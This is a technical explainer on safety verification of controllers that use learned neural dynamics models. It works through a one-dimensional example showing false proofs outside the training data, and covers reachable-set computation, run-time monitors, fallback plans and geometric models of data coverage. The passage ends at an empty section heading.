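# Keeping verified trajectories inside the training data of a learned dynamics model

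## Why can a proof about a learned dynamics model fail where there was no data?

Engineers who want to prove that a machine will behave safely need a description of how it moves. The machine's *state* is the list of numbers that specifies its current condition; for a drone, this might be position, speed and tilt. An *action* is something that can be done to the machine, such as setting the thrust of each rotor, and a *controller* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The *dynamics* give the next state from the current state and action. If f is the true dynamics, then next x = f(x, u) for a state x and an action u. The dynamics and the controller form a *closed loop* when each one's output is the other's input. The *horizon* is the number of steps the guarantee must cover.

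For many machines, nobody can write f down accurately because friction, slip and flexing parts make the textbook equations unreliable, as Knuth, Chou and colleagues note in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020). The usual substitute is a *learned dynamics model*, written g, which is a neural network that predicts the next state from the present state and action. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) cuts recorded runs into single transitions and trains the network to predict the change of state in each one, minimizing the mean squared error. It then tests the network over several steps by feeding its predictions back in and comparing the results with recordings held back from training. Training and testing both rely on recordings, so a network can do well on both and still be badly wrong in places the machine never went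 while being recorded.

Training data nearly always leave some states and actions uncovered. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes this partial coverage as typical of the fixed data sets from which controllers learn. Sometimes the gap is deliberate. In *Physics-guided neural networks for feedforward control with input-to-state stability guarantees* (2023), the data omit part of the operating range because the experimenters judged it unsafe to drive their machine along its full stroke while a test signal shook its input. The data often lack the states closest to danger, which a safety proof has to cover.

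### What a verifier computes

A simulation follows the trajectory from one starting state, while a verifier covers a whole set of starting states at once. After each step, the verifier computes the *reachable set*, which is all the states the closed loop can be in at that step. *Closing the Loop* (2026) writes this as a sequence of sets, each the image of the previous one under one step of the loop. If no set in the sequence contains a failure state, no trajectory from the starting set fails within the horizon.

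Finding the exact reachable set usually takes too much computation, so tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set that certainly contains the exact one and is usually larger. Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli (2023) explain in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that if the larger set stays inside the safe states, so does the exact one. But if the larger set touches the failure states, this doesn't prove that a real trajectory reaches them, because the overlap may come only from slack in the computation. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues use the standard terms for this in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022). Their method is sound because every simulated output lies in the computed set, and incomplete because some points in that set may not correspond to any simulation.

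In much of this work, only the controller is a network. Jafarpour and colleagues assume they know the machine's equations. Their tool uses CROWN, an algorithm that bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its input over a whole box of inputs. The tool then combines these bounds with the known equations to carry the box forward in time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, traces such tools up to NNV 2.0, which also handles neural ordinary differential equations, where a network gives the rate at which a state changes. When a network also models the machine, the whole loop consists of networks. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues unroll this loop by alternating the controller and machine networks for each control step in the horizon, which produces one long chain of layers that the tool processes in order.

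Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, compute reachable sets fast enough to use while a robot is planning. Their tool alternates between bounding the controller's output over the current set of states and propagating states and actions together through the dynamics. On six coupled quadrotors, with 72 numbers in the state, the computed sets were on average only 1.37 times as wide in position as those from dense sampling. However, they write of their planner that "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics", which limits what the computation establishes. They add that a user can widen the sets by a calibrated bound on the model's error, but this requires having such a bound.

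### A false proof on a system with one number

Take a system whose state is a single number x and whose action is a single number u, with true dynamics

next x = f(x, u) = 1.5x + u.

Left alone, x grows by half at every step, so the controller has to push it back towards zero, and its push is limited:

u = −clip(x, −0.4, 0.4).

Here clip(x, a, b) returns x if x lies between a and b, and otherwise whichever of a and b is nearer. The system fails if |x| reaches 1.5. The data contain every pair with |x| at most 1 and |u| at most 0.4, without noise. (No real data set is this good, which is the point: nothing that goes wrong below comes from having too few samples inside the range.) The learned model is

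g(x, u) = 1.5 clip(x, −1, 1) + u.

Clipping changes nothing when |x| is at most 1, so g equals f on all the data. g therefore has zero error on the training data and on any held-out sample from the same range.

Both clips are small neural networks. A ReLU unit, the commonest building block, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and for a below b

clip(x, a, b) = a + ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − b).

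The controller needs two such units, and the model needs four: two for the clipped state and two to carry the action through unchanged, since u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u). Clipping is not unusual in a network. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) proves that two extra hidden layers are enough to keep a neural controller's action within fixed limits without changing any action already within them.

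We can now verify the closed loop of g and the controller from all starts in [−1, 1]. The crudest method bounds the two terms of g separately. The first term lies in [−1.5, 1.5] and the action in [−0.4, 0.4], so the next state lies in [−1.9, 1.9]. This interval overlaps the failure states, so the bound does not prove safety. It is loose because it ignores that the controller always opposes a large x. Splitting the starting interval into three pieces takes this into account. For x between 0.4 and 1, the action is exactly −0.4 and the next state lies in [0.2, 1.1]. By symmetry, for x between −1 and −0.4, the next state lies in [−1.1, −0.2]. For the middle piece, even the separate bounds give [−1, 1]. The next state from any start in [−1, 1] therefore lies in [−1.1, 1.1].

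One more step closes the argument. For x between 1 and 1.1 the clip returns 1, and the next state is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. So the interval [−1.1, 1.1] maps into itself, and no trajectory of the model that starts in [−1, 1] ever gets beyond 1.1. Failure begins at 1.5. That "proves" safety for every horizon, and as a statement about g the proof contains no mistake. (Working tools gain precision by the same kind of cutting. Shen and Chou report that splitting the input into eight parts shrank the volume of their reachable sets from 91.94 to 27.56.)

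The true system, started at 0.95, fails at step 4.

| Step | True state | Action on the true system | Is the pair in the data? | State according to g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | −0.4 | yes | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.025 | −0.4 | no | 1.025 |
| 2 | 1.138 | −0.4 | no | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.306 | −0.4 | no | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.559 | failed | no | 1.1 |

At 0.95, the true dynamics add 0.475 to the state and the controller subtracts 0.4, so the state rises slightly. As the state rises, the dynamics add more while the controller still subtracts 0.4, so the state grows faster. The model predicts the first step exactly and the second with an error of less than 0.04. After that, it predicts that the state will stay at 1.1 forever, while the true state keeps growing.

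A better verifier would not have helped, because this kind of tool takes as input the weights of the two networks, the starting set and the failure set, but not the training data. A network returns a number for every input, including those where nobody took measurements. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) stress in *Exactness at Inference* that a network performs the same operation far from its training data as it does on that data, so nothing in the computation shows where the trajectory leaves the region the data cover.

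Changing tools would not solve this problem. A second machine could have true dynamics 1.5 clip(x, −1, 1) + u, perhaps because some part of it saturates. Recordings from the range above would be identical for the two machines, so the same training would give the same network, and the same verifier would produce the same proof. That proof would be correct for the second machine and false for the first. Because the two machines would give the same data and the same network, no analysis of either can tell the machines apart. Analysis can still show that the proof relied on values of g where there was no data.

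### What a network returns far from its data

The clipped model is a partly contrived example, because a plain ReLU network trained in the ordinary way would probably continue the line correctly, and a verifier would then find the failure. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a two-layer ReLU network, trained by gradient descent in an idealised limit of infinite width, converges to the right linear function everywhere if the true function is linear and the data surround the origin in every direction. The example meets these conditions on the function and the data. It uses linear dynamics so that a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. Most machines have nonlinear dynamics, so the proof does not cover them.

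Xu and colleagues prove that, along any direction away from the origin, the same kind of network approaches a straight line whatever the true function does, so it cannot keep following a curved function. In their experiments, this happened almost as soon as the input left the training range. Straight lines fitted to the networks' outputs there had coefficients of determination above 0.99. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They also failed on linear functions when the training data covered only some directions, for instance when one input stayed constant. A dynamics model could fail in the same way if one of the machine's settings never changed in the recordings used to train it.

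Rocha and colleagues show that a network's predictions outside its training data depend on the type of hidden unit it uses. They trained three networks, each with 64 hidden units, on the function x² for x between −3 and 3. All three fitted that range almost exactly but diverged outside it. The ReLU network continued along its last slope, roughly the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The sigmoid network, whose units have bounded outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models. It stayed closest to the parabola just outside the data, but in a companion run, a GELU network returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

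Large networks can also produce flat continuations like the one in the running example. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight data sets and found that predictions tended towards a constant as inputs moved away from the training data. The constant was often close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's biases (fixed offsets) determine most of the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and none of their tests involved dynamics, so the evidence is indirect for a model that predicts motion from camera images. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two patterns by attributing them to different settings. Predictions continue along a slope in networks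 with few inputs and an unbounded output, but tend to flatten in those with many inputs, normalised layers or bounded outputs. They consider the flat case more dangerous in some respects, since people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value, such as the 1.1 in the table, than an absurd one.

People also flatten a model's output by hand when they clip its predictions to a fixed range. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that clipping the states its learned models generated to the range from −10 to 10 was necessary when comparing the models with a simulator.

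A wrong extrapolation can lead to a false proof or a false alarm, depending on the machine. If the true state accelerates away from safety, a model that levels off or continues in a straight line understates the danger, which can make a proof false. If the machine has a physical stop that the model lacks, the straight line overstates the danger and can raise a false alarm. Direct measurements on machines also show that accuracy falls outside the training data, though not always drastically. *Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics* (2019) trained a network with built-in physical relations on ten slow runs of a slider-crank, the linkage that turns rotation into back-and-forth motion, and tested it at the highest speed. The error grew once the signals left the training range, but the predictions kept the general shape of the motion. The consequences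 can be worse in control. When Knuth and colleagues planned motions for a quadrotor and a robot arm with learned dynamics, a baseline that used the same dynamics but ignored the model's error could drift off its plan and become unsafe.

### Support, covered region and departure

The *training-data support* is the set of state-action pairs that the data-generating distribution can produce. Xu and colleagues define extrapolation as evaluating a network on an input outside the support. In the example, the support is the rectangle with |x| at most 1 and |u| at most 0.4, which is known exactly only because the example specifies it. For a real machine, the support is unknown and only a finite list of samples is available. A verifier needs an explicit set to test points against, so someone has to choose a *covered region*, D, to use in place of the support. In the example, D is the same rectangle.

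A *departure* occurs when a trajectory's state-action pair falls outside D. The true trajectory from 0.95 departs at step 1, with the pair (1.025, −0.4), three steps before it fails. This departure can be detected without access to the true system, because g equals f throughout D and so the true and predicted trajectories agree up to and including the first state outside. The reachable set from the false proof, [−1.1, 1.1], extends 0.1 beyond D at each end. If a model is only approximately right on D, its trajectory can diverge from the true one before departure, so Knuth and colleagues also derive a bound on the model's error from the distance to the data.

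The definitions use state-action pairs because a model can be wrong about an unfamiliar action even in a familiar state. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) illustrates this with a toy problem in which the next state depends only on the action. The best action in the data is 0.3. A model trained on those data wrongly predicted that an action near 1, which was not in the data, would lead to the best next state, and a controller trained against the model chose that action. Knuth and colleagues define their trusted domain over states and actions jointly, and *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures novelty as the distance from a state-action pair to the nearest pair in the data.

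Checking the state and the action separately is not enough either. Suppose the recordings in the running example came from runs under the controller above, with starts in [−1, 1] and each run cut off once |x| passed 1. The data would cover every state in [−1, 1] and every action in [−0.4, 0.4], but only in pairs on the bent line u = −clip(x, −0.4, 0.4). A network that computes 1.5x − clip(x, −0.4, 0.4), without using the action, fits such data perfectly. If a different controller applies u = 0.4 at x = 0.9, both values are in the data, but the pair is not. The network predicts 0.95, which is within the recorded range, while the true next state is 1.75 and the system has failed in a single step. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, assume that a learned model applies only within a "working zone" of states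 derived from samples, and they bound the inputs by a separate interval. A zone and an interval drawn this way around these recordings would count the pair (0.9, 0.4) as covered.

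## Should staying inside the data be assumed or proved?

A verifier can use the covered region D in two ways. It can assume that trajectories stay inside D and ignore every state outside. Or it can treat staying inside as an obligation, which means showing that no trajectory gets out. Take a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the true dynamics under the controller, with u_s the action at step s and T the horizon. The assumption version of the claim is

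for every start x₀ and every t ≤ T: if (x_s, u_s) ∈ D for all s < t, then x_t is safe.

The obligation version is

for every start x₀ and every t ≤ T: (x_s, u_s) ∈ D for all s < t, and x_t is safe.

The assumption and obligation formulas differ only in their connective. If a trajectory leaves D at step 1, it already violates the obligation formula, but from step 2 onwards it satisfies the assumption formula whatever it does, because the "if" part is false.

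For a network that judges one input at a time, it is often sensible to assume that the input lies inside the data. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) verify properties of the form "if the input meets this precondition, the output meets this postcondition". In their example, a classifier of handwritten digits should be confident whenever it answers 0 or 9. An unrestricted verifier finds counterexamples that are pure noise, which the classifier will never be shown in practice. *VeriFlow* therefore limits the search to inputs that a density estimator, a model of how probable each input is, rates highly, so that the counterexamples come from within the data distribution.

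That works because a classifier's answer doesn't affect which image comes next. In a closed loop, however, whether the precondition keeps holding depends on the behaviour the proof is about.

### Cutting the reachable set down to the data

The assumption is easy to build into a verifier by having it discard the part of the reachable set outside D after each step and continue from the rest. In the running example, the starts in [−1, 1] lead to [−1.1, 1.1], which contains no failure state. Cutting this back to D gives [−1, 1] again, so every later step repeats the first and no set reaches 1.5. The procedure thus "proves" safety for every horizon from every start in [−1, 1], although the true system fails at step 4 when started from 0.95.

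The error is easier to see when 0.95 is the only starting state. The reachable set at step 1 is then the single state 1.025. Cutting removes that state, so all later sets are empty. An empty set contains no failure states, so the verifier passes every remaining step without checking any states.

Unlike the original false proof, this one never uses the wrong values of g outside D. Replacing g with the true dynamics would give the same false conclusion, so a better model would not fix the problem. The computation does establish that the system is safe up to and including the first state outside D. Starting from 0.95, those states are 0.95 and 1.025, and both are safe. The result does not cover the failure three steps later.

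A guarantee of this kind can be nearly empty. Replace the controller by one that pushes only a quarter as hard, u = −clip(x, −0.1, 0.1). The starts in [−1, 1] now lead to [−1.4, 1.4], still short of failure, and after the cut the argument goes round as before. Yet from every start further than 0.2 from zero, this controller lets the true state grow until it fails. Four fifths of the starting interval is lost and the procedure reports no problem. (A verifier that looks for failures only after cutting would be worse still. D contains no failure states, so that check can't fail for any controller.)

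### Is it circular to prove containment with the model?

Proving that the system stays inside D seems circular. The verifier has to predict where the system goes, and its only predictor is a learned model that nobody trusts outside D. So the verifier apparently has to know that the system stays inside D before it can trust the model's prediction that it does.

The way out is that a departure has to happen for the first time at some particular step, and the pair just before it was still covered. The argument needs one condition on the model's error:

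‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ ε for every pair (x, u) in D.

Knuth and colleagues impose this condition on their trusted domain. Given such an ε, the verifier starts with R₀, the set of starting states. At each step, it checks that every pair (x, u) lies in D, where x is in R_t and u is the controller's action at x. If any pair doesn't, the verifier stops and the proof fails. Otherwise, it computes a set R_{t+1} that contains, for each pair, every point within ε of g(x, u).

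If every check up to the horizon succeeds, no true trajectory leaves D before the horizon. Suppose one did, for the first time at step k. This cannot happen at step 0, because the verifier checked the starting pairs. At each step before k the pair was covered, so g was right to within ε and the true next state landed in the computed set. By induction from step 0, x_k is in R_k. But the verifier also checked that every state in R_k gives a covered pair, so the trajectory cannot leave D at step k. The argument holds whatever g returns outside D.

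The error bound ε must hold at every pair in D, whereas training only makes the error small on average. It must also hold for the machine at the time of use, which may differ slightly from the machine that produced the recordings. Proving that the trajectory stays in D removes the need to assume it, but the bound ε must still be assumed.

In the running example ε is zero, and the verifier rejects the start 0.95 because its next state, 1.025, lies outside D. It accepts the starting interval [−0.7, 0.7]. For x between 0.4 and 0.7, the next state is 1.5x − 0.4, which lies between 0.2 and 0.65. For smaller positive x it is 0.5x, and negative states mirror this. Every next state lies in [−0.65, 0.65], inside the starting interval, so the proof holds for every horizon, this time for the true system as well. If the true dynamics were known only to lie within 0.05 of g on D, the verifier would widen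 the next set to [−0.7, 0.7], the same as the starting interval, and the proof would still hold.

The sets can widen at every step until D no longer has room for them. Knuth and colleagues avoid this with feedback. Their controller measures the machine's actual state and picks the action that, according to the model, returns it to the plan in one step. They prove by induction on the steps that the error is at most ε at the start and end of each step. To keep the true state in D, they require the model's prediction to land at least ε inside D's edge.

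Their experiments show why the proof has to cover the executed trajectory and not just the plan. In a two-dimensional test system with ε = 0.215, they planned trajectories between 70 random pairs of start and goal. With feedback, the system never strayed more than 0.199 from a plan made inside the trusted domain. Without feedback, the largest deviation in a run averaged 12.84, and in the run they illustrate, the system drifted out of the domain and diverged. But feedback computed from an inaccurate model can be worse than none. When they applied feedback on the quadrotor to plans made without regard to the domain, the average largest deviation rose from 4.29 to 10.59, which they take as a sign that the model is highly inaccurate outside the domain.

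### Which way to round the sets

Verifiers rarely have the exact reachable set or the exact covered region, so a proof of containment uses a larger set that contains the reachable set and a smaller region that lies inside the covered region. If the larger set fits inside the smaller region, the exact reachable set must also fit inside the exact covered region. Underestimating the reachable set or overestimating the covered region can produce a false proof. Cutting is an extreme case, because it trims the reachable set until it fits.

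If staying inside the data is assumed, the region should be rounded outwards so that the proof leaves out none of the data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, did this for an Audi network that turns camera images into the next waypoint and heading for a car. Verifying over all possible pixel values kept producing counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture. So they recorded the values that neurons in a late layer took on the training images, and enclosed them in a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. If one neuron's recorded values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof covered that whole interval. Separate intervals often made the region too large to prove anything useful, so they sometimes also bounded the differences between neighbouring neurons. They could then prove that the network never suggests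 steering far left when the road bends right, but not that it never suggests going straight there. They concede that a region built around training values may still miss values that real images produce.

When the network is a learned dynamics model, the assumed region can be rounded outwards only as far as the error condition still holds. This limit doesn't apply to the Audi network, which is itself the component under study, so the verifier computes what it really outputs, even on unfamiliar images. A dynamics model only stands in for a machine, and a larger region includes pairs for which nobody has bounded the model's error. Suppose the state range of D in the running example is extended from 1 to 1.4. The model still keeps every state within 1.1, so the verifier concludes that the system is safe up to and including its first state beyond 1.4. But the true system, started at 0.95, stays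 inside the extended region for three steps, and its first state beyond 1.4 is already a failure, so even the conditional claim is now false.

### Checking the assumption while the system runs

An assumption that hasn't been proved in advance can still be checked in operation. The general pattern is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which one proves a property of one part of a system under a stated assumption about the rest, then establishes the assumption separately. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express this as an implication: if the guarantee holds for the model and the assumption is true, then a guarantee holds for the real system. If the assumption fails, the guarantee still holds for the model but implies nothing about the real system.

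People don't always write these assumptions down, though an explicit D at least gives an engineer something to check. Li and his co-authors extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. Claims that a model is faithful to the machine over its stated domain made up 14.3% of the labels they assigned, second only to assumptions about the choice of mathematical abstraction. Assumptions about the neural networks themselves were rare, since most papers treated a network as just another model.

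Cheng and colleagues accept their proof "conditionally", provided that a *run-time monitor*, a program that checks the assumption during operation, warns when a neuron's value leaves the polyhedron. For a dynamics model, the monitor would test whether the state and the controller's proposed action, as a pair, lie in D before the machine carries out the action.

The monitor's test has to err on the strict side. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, require the monitored condition to imply the assumption used in the proof. If the sensor in the running example were accurate to within 0.02, the monitor would have to raise the alarm at any reading beyond 0.98, so that no alarm would mean the state was within 1. But a monitor that is too strict raises needless alarms. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled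 Autonomous Systems* (2023) addresses this by analysing the system without its perception network and computing the weakest assumption on the network's outputs that still guarantees safety. That assumption can then serve as the monitor. D comes from the data rather than the safety property, so an alarm on leaving D can come long before any danger, or too late.

Checking membership in D also does not test the error condition. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe a delivery drone whose actuators slowly wear out until its learned dynamics model is dangerously wrong. The drone might fly through familiar states with familiar commands the whole time, so a monitor for D would raise no alarm. Detecting the error requires comparing the model's predictions with what actually happens.

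One of the monitors that Ruchkin and colleagues built does make this comparison, for dynamics equations rather than a learned model, and another estimates whether the state was among those the proof covered. Each outputs a confidence that its assumption holds. They tested the monitors on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle tracking a pipeline, both with neural controllers. The product of the two confidences was higher for a safe case than for an unsafe one about 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the underwater vehicle, where guessing would give 50%. Each monitor alone scored between 66% and 80%. Monitoring the assumptions therefore helps predict failures, but it doesn't prove that the system will stay safe.

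Some recent work relies on monitoring from the outset. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) deals with barrier certificates, functions of the state whose behaviour along a trajectory is meant to show that the system stays safe. When such a function is learned from data with incomplete coverage, complete verification may not be possible. The method instead accumulates statistical evidence during the run that the certificate's condition is failing, and triggers an intervention when there is enough. Monitors are also hard to test properly. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) stress that rigorous design depends heavily on data from outside the intended operating conditions, and such data tend to be missing.

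### What must happen after the alarm

Halting a program when a check fails does not stop a machine that is already moving. For this sort of reason, Platzer (2013) argues in *Safety & Contracts* that proof in advance may matter more than run-time checking in physical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also cautions that producing a monitor is not the same as providing run-time assurance.

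In the running example, a monitor for D correctly raises an alarm at 1.025, but the alarm has no effect because the controller is already applying its maximum input, as it was at 0.95, before there was any violation to detect.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always take some action, even just after a monitor flags one of its components as unreliable. The emergency action can itself be dangerous, for instance if a drone lands on a busy road. They suggest using the robot's decisions to keep its learned components within familiar conditions, such as by avoiding aggressive manoeuvres where there are few data. This makes monitors simpler to design and emergencies rarer, and in effect makes the controller responsible for maintaining coverage.

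Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, work out the conditions a fallback must meet for a robot with known dynamics that may lose its vision network. The fallback may use only the sensors that still work. It must end in a *recovery set*, where a simple policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely; for a drone, this might be the set of states in which it has landed somewhere harmless. It must also exist before the failure. At every step, their planner computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that share a first action, so that if the alarm comes at the next step, the robot can still carry out the fallback.

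In one of their simulations, a drone has to cross a road. It slows down on the near side and crosses only once it has found a fallback that reaches the far side. A planner that looks for a fallback only after the vision has failed crash-lands the drone on the road. Their safety theorem also requires the vision error to have stayed within its bound at every step before the alarm, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the alarm comes after the error has exceeded that bound.

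The same demands apply when the unreliable component is a dynamics model. Give the running example an emergency brake that pushes the state towards zero with a force of 0.6. The first state outside D can be as far out as 1.1, and from there the brake takes the true state to 1.05 and then to 0.975, back inside the data. If the ordinary controller took over at that point, the state would leave again on the next step. The brake has to stay on for two more steps, through 0.863 to 0.694, which lies in the interval [−0.7, 0.7] from which the controller provably keeps the system inside D. (A safety filter would intervene earlier, by overriding any action that leads out of a safe set.)

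The brake's force of 0.6 and the states in which the brake first comes on both lie outside D, so the learned model is no evidence that the brake works. An engineer would need separate brake tests or trustworthy equations for that range, and would then have to prove that the brake succeeds from every state in which the alarm can first sound.

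## Which geometric sets can stand for the region the data covers?

An engineer has to build the region D from a finite list of recorded state-action pairs. A verifier must be able to check whether whole sets lie inside D, and D should contain little space without data, because the proof relies on the model everywhere in D.

An L-shaped data set makes the empty space easy to calculate. If samples densely fill the square with corners at (0, 0) and (2, 2), except for the unit square where both coordinates exceed 1, the data cover an area of 3 and leave an area of 1 empty. Knuth and colleagues drew the 9,000 training states for their two-dimensional test system from an L-shaped part of the plane.

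### One convex shape around all the data

The *bounding box* spans the smallest to the largest recorded value of each coordinate, and finding it takes one pass through the samples. A reachable set given as intervals lies inside the box if each interval lies within the box's range for that coordinate, which takes two comparisons per coordinate to check. Yang and colleagues apply this test after widening the predicted intervals by ε at both ends.

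The box wrongly accepts combinations of values that occur only separately in the data. Around the L, it is the full square of area 4, a quarter of which holds no data. A box also fits badly around slanted data. Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions*, simulated traffic on a road and estimated which pairs of densities its last two segments could have at the same time. The possible pairs formed roughly a slanted parallelogram, so even the tightest box around them was partly empty.

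The *convex hull* is the set of all weighted averages of the samples, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the data. The hull of the L has an edge that runs straight across the missing corner from (1, 2) to (2, 1). Its area is 3.5, and a seventh of that area contains no data.

A linear program (an optimization problem with linear constraints) can test whether a single pair is a weighted average of the samples, and so lies inside the hull. A reachable box lies inside the hull exactly when all its corners do, but a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. It is often better to compute the hull's flat faces, each an inequality of the form a·z ≤ b. On a box, a·z is largest when each coordinate is at the upper end of its interval if its coefficient in a is positive, and at the lower end if it is negative, so checking each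 face takes only one short sum. Computing the faces takes little computation in two or three dimensions, but in the worst case their number grows roughly as the number of samples to the power n/2.

The slanted face of the L's hull gives the constraint x + y ≤ 3. Suppose the reachable set is the box with x from 1.2 to 1.4 and y from 1.3 to 1.5. The largest value of x + y in the box is 2.9, so the box satisfies this constraint even though it lies entirely in the missing corner.

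A *zonotope* is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. With two generators in the plane it is a parallelogram, which would suit the traffic data. Verifiers often use zonotopes for reachable sets because applying a linear map to a zonotope gives another zonotope, which can be computed by mapping the centre and generators. An engineer can build one around data by pointing the generators in the directions in which the data vary most and lengthening them until every sample is inside.

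It is easy to check whether a reachable zonotope stays within a region bounded by flat faces. For a face with normal vector a, the largest value of a·z over the zonotope is a·c plus the sum of |a·gᵢ|, where c is the centre and the gᵢ are the generators. When D is also a zonotope, an exact test can take a lot of computation, because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of generators. An alternative is to use a linear program to look for a way to write the reachable set's centre and generators as combinations of those of D, with coefficients small enough that no point falls outside. A solution proves containment, but the reachable set may still be inside D if no solution exists.

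Zonotopes are symmetric about their centres, so one that cuts off the empty corner of the square must also cut off the opposite corner, which is full of data in the L. Moving the centre only makes the zonotope larger, so the smallest zonotope around the L is again the full square.

The *minimum-volume ellipsoid* is the smallest ellipsoid that contains every sample, and finding it is a convex optimization problem. Storing the ellipsoid takes few numbers, however many samples there are. To test a reachable zonotope, a verifier can change coordinates so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 1, then add the distance between the two centres to the lengths of all the zonotope's generators. If the total is at most 1, the zonotope is inside the ellipsoid. This test takes little computation but can reject zonotopes that do fit. The smallest ellipse around the L has an area of about 5.19, of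 which 42% is empty, so it fits the L less closely than the box does.

An ellipse can also bring back the false proof in the running example. The smallest ellipse around the rectangle with |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.4 consists of the pairs with

x²/2 + u²/0.32 ≤ 1.

At u = 0 the ellipse reaches |x| = 1.41, well beyond the data. Starting from 0.95, the weak controller, which pushes with at most 0.1, moves the state to 1.325. The ellipse contains the pair (1.325, −0.1), and the model predicts a next state of 1.4, which is safe, so the verifier accepts a two-step proof. The true state at step 2 is 1.89, which is a failure. The proof is wrong because the ellipse includes pairs outside the rectangle, where the error bound of zero doesn't hold.

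### Balls around the samples

A union of balls can follow a curved or disconnected data set because it treats every pair within a distance r of a sample as covered. Knuth and colleagues build their trusted domain this way. They omit training points where the model's error is more than a set number of standard deviations above its mean, so the domain excludes places where the model fits the data badly. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) puts a ball around every training point instead, and lets the error bound vary from place to place.

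After choosing r, there is nothing to fit, but the verifier has to store the samples. If r is too small, the balls leave gaps between neighbouring samples, and the verifier rejects harmless trajectories. If r is too large, the balls fill the notch in the L.

The verifier can easily check whether a box lies inside a single ball. It finds the box's farthest corner from the centre by taking the farther end of each interval, then checks that this corner is in the ball. But a reachable set can lie inside a union of balls without fitting in any one of them. For example, balls of radius r = 0.35 around samples at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line are the intervals [−0.35, 0.35], [0.15, 0.85] and [0.65, 1.35]. Together they contain the reachable set [0.1, 0.9], but no single ball does, because the set is 0.8 long and each ball is 0.7 long.

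Splitting the reachable set solves this. Halving [0.1, 0.9] gives [0.1, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.9], neither of which fits in one ball. Halving again gives four pieces that each fit: [0.1, 0.3] lies in the ball around 0, [0.3, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.7] in the ball around 0.5, and [0.7, 0.9] in the ball around 1. The verifier has tested seven intervals and proved that the union of the balls contains the whole set.

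If a bounded reachable set, edge included, lies inside a union of open balls, there is always some size below which every piece fits in a single ball, so splitting eventually succeeds. If the midpoint of some piece lies outside every ball, the verifier can stop and report that the set isn't covered. The cost depends on how thinly the balls overlap, since a narrow overlap needs small pieces, and halving every side of an n-dimensional box produces 2ⁿ of them. A search tree over the samples avoids comparing each piece with every ball. (An exact answer can be expensive for any method. Even with boxes in place of balls, the problem includes deciding whether a logical formula is true for every assignment of its variables: each box can stand for one clause, and the boxes fill a cube exactly when the formula is always true.)

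Knuth and colleagues call the general check difficult and avoid it. Their feedback keeps the true state within ε of the plan, so they have to cover only a ball of radius ε around each planned pair. They require r to exceed ε. A single training point within r − ε of the pair is then enough, because the ball of radius ε around the pair fits inside the ball of radius r around that point. One nearest-neighbour search therefore replaces the splitting. This test rejects pairs whose surroundings are covered only by several balls together.

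We can also fix the region first, then add samples until the balls around them cover it. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this for a network that imitates a slower, optimization-based controller. It fills a bounding box with 1,231,052 points so that balls of radius 0.0222 around them cover the whole set of states, which means the dispersion is at most 0.0222. The points are states only, because the network takes a state and returns an action. A dynamics model would need the same coverage over states and actions together. The method also requires querying the system at any chosen point, which is possible with a simulator but not with a fixed set of recordings.

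### Occupied grid cells

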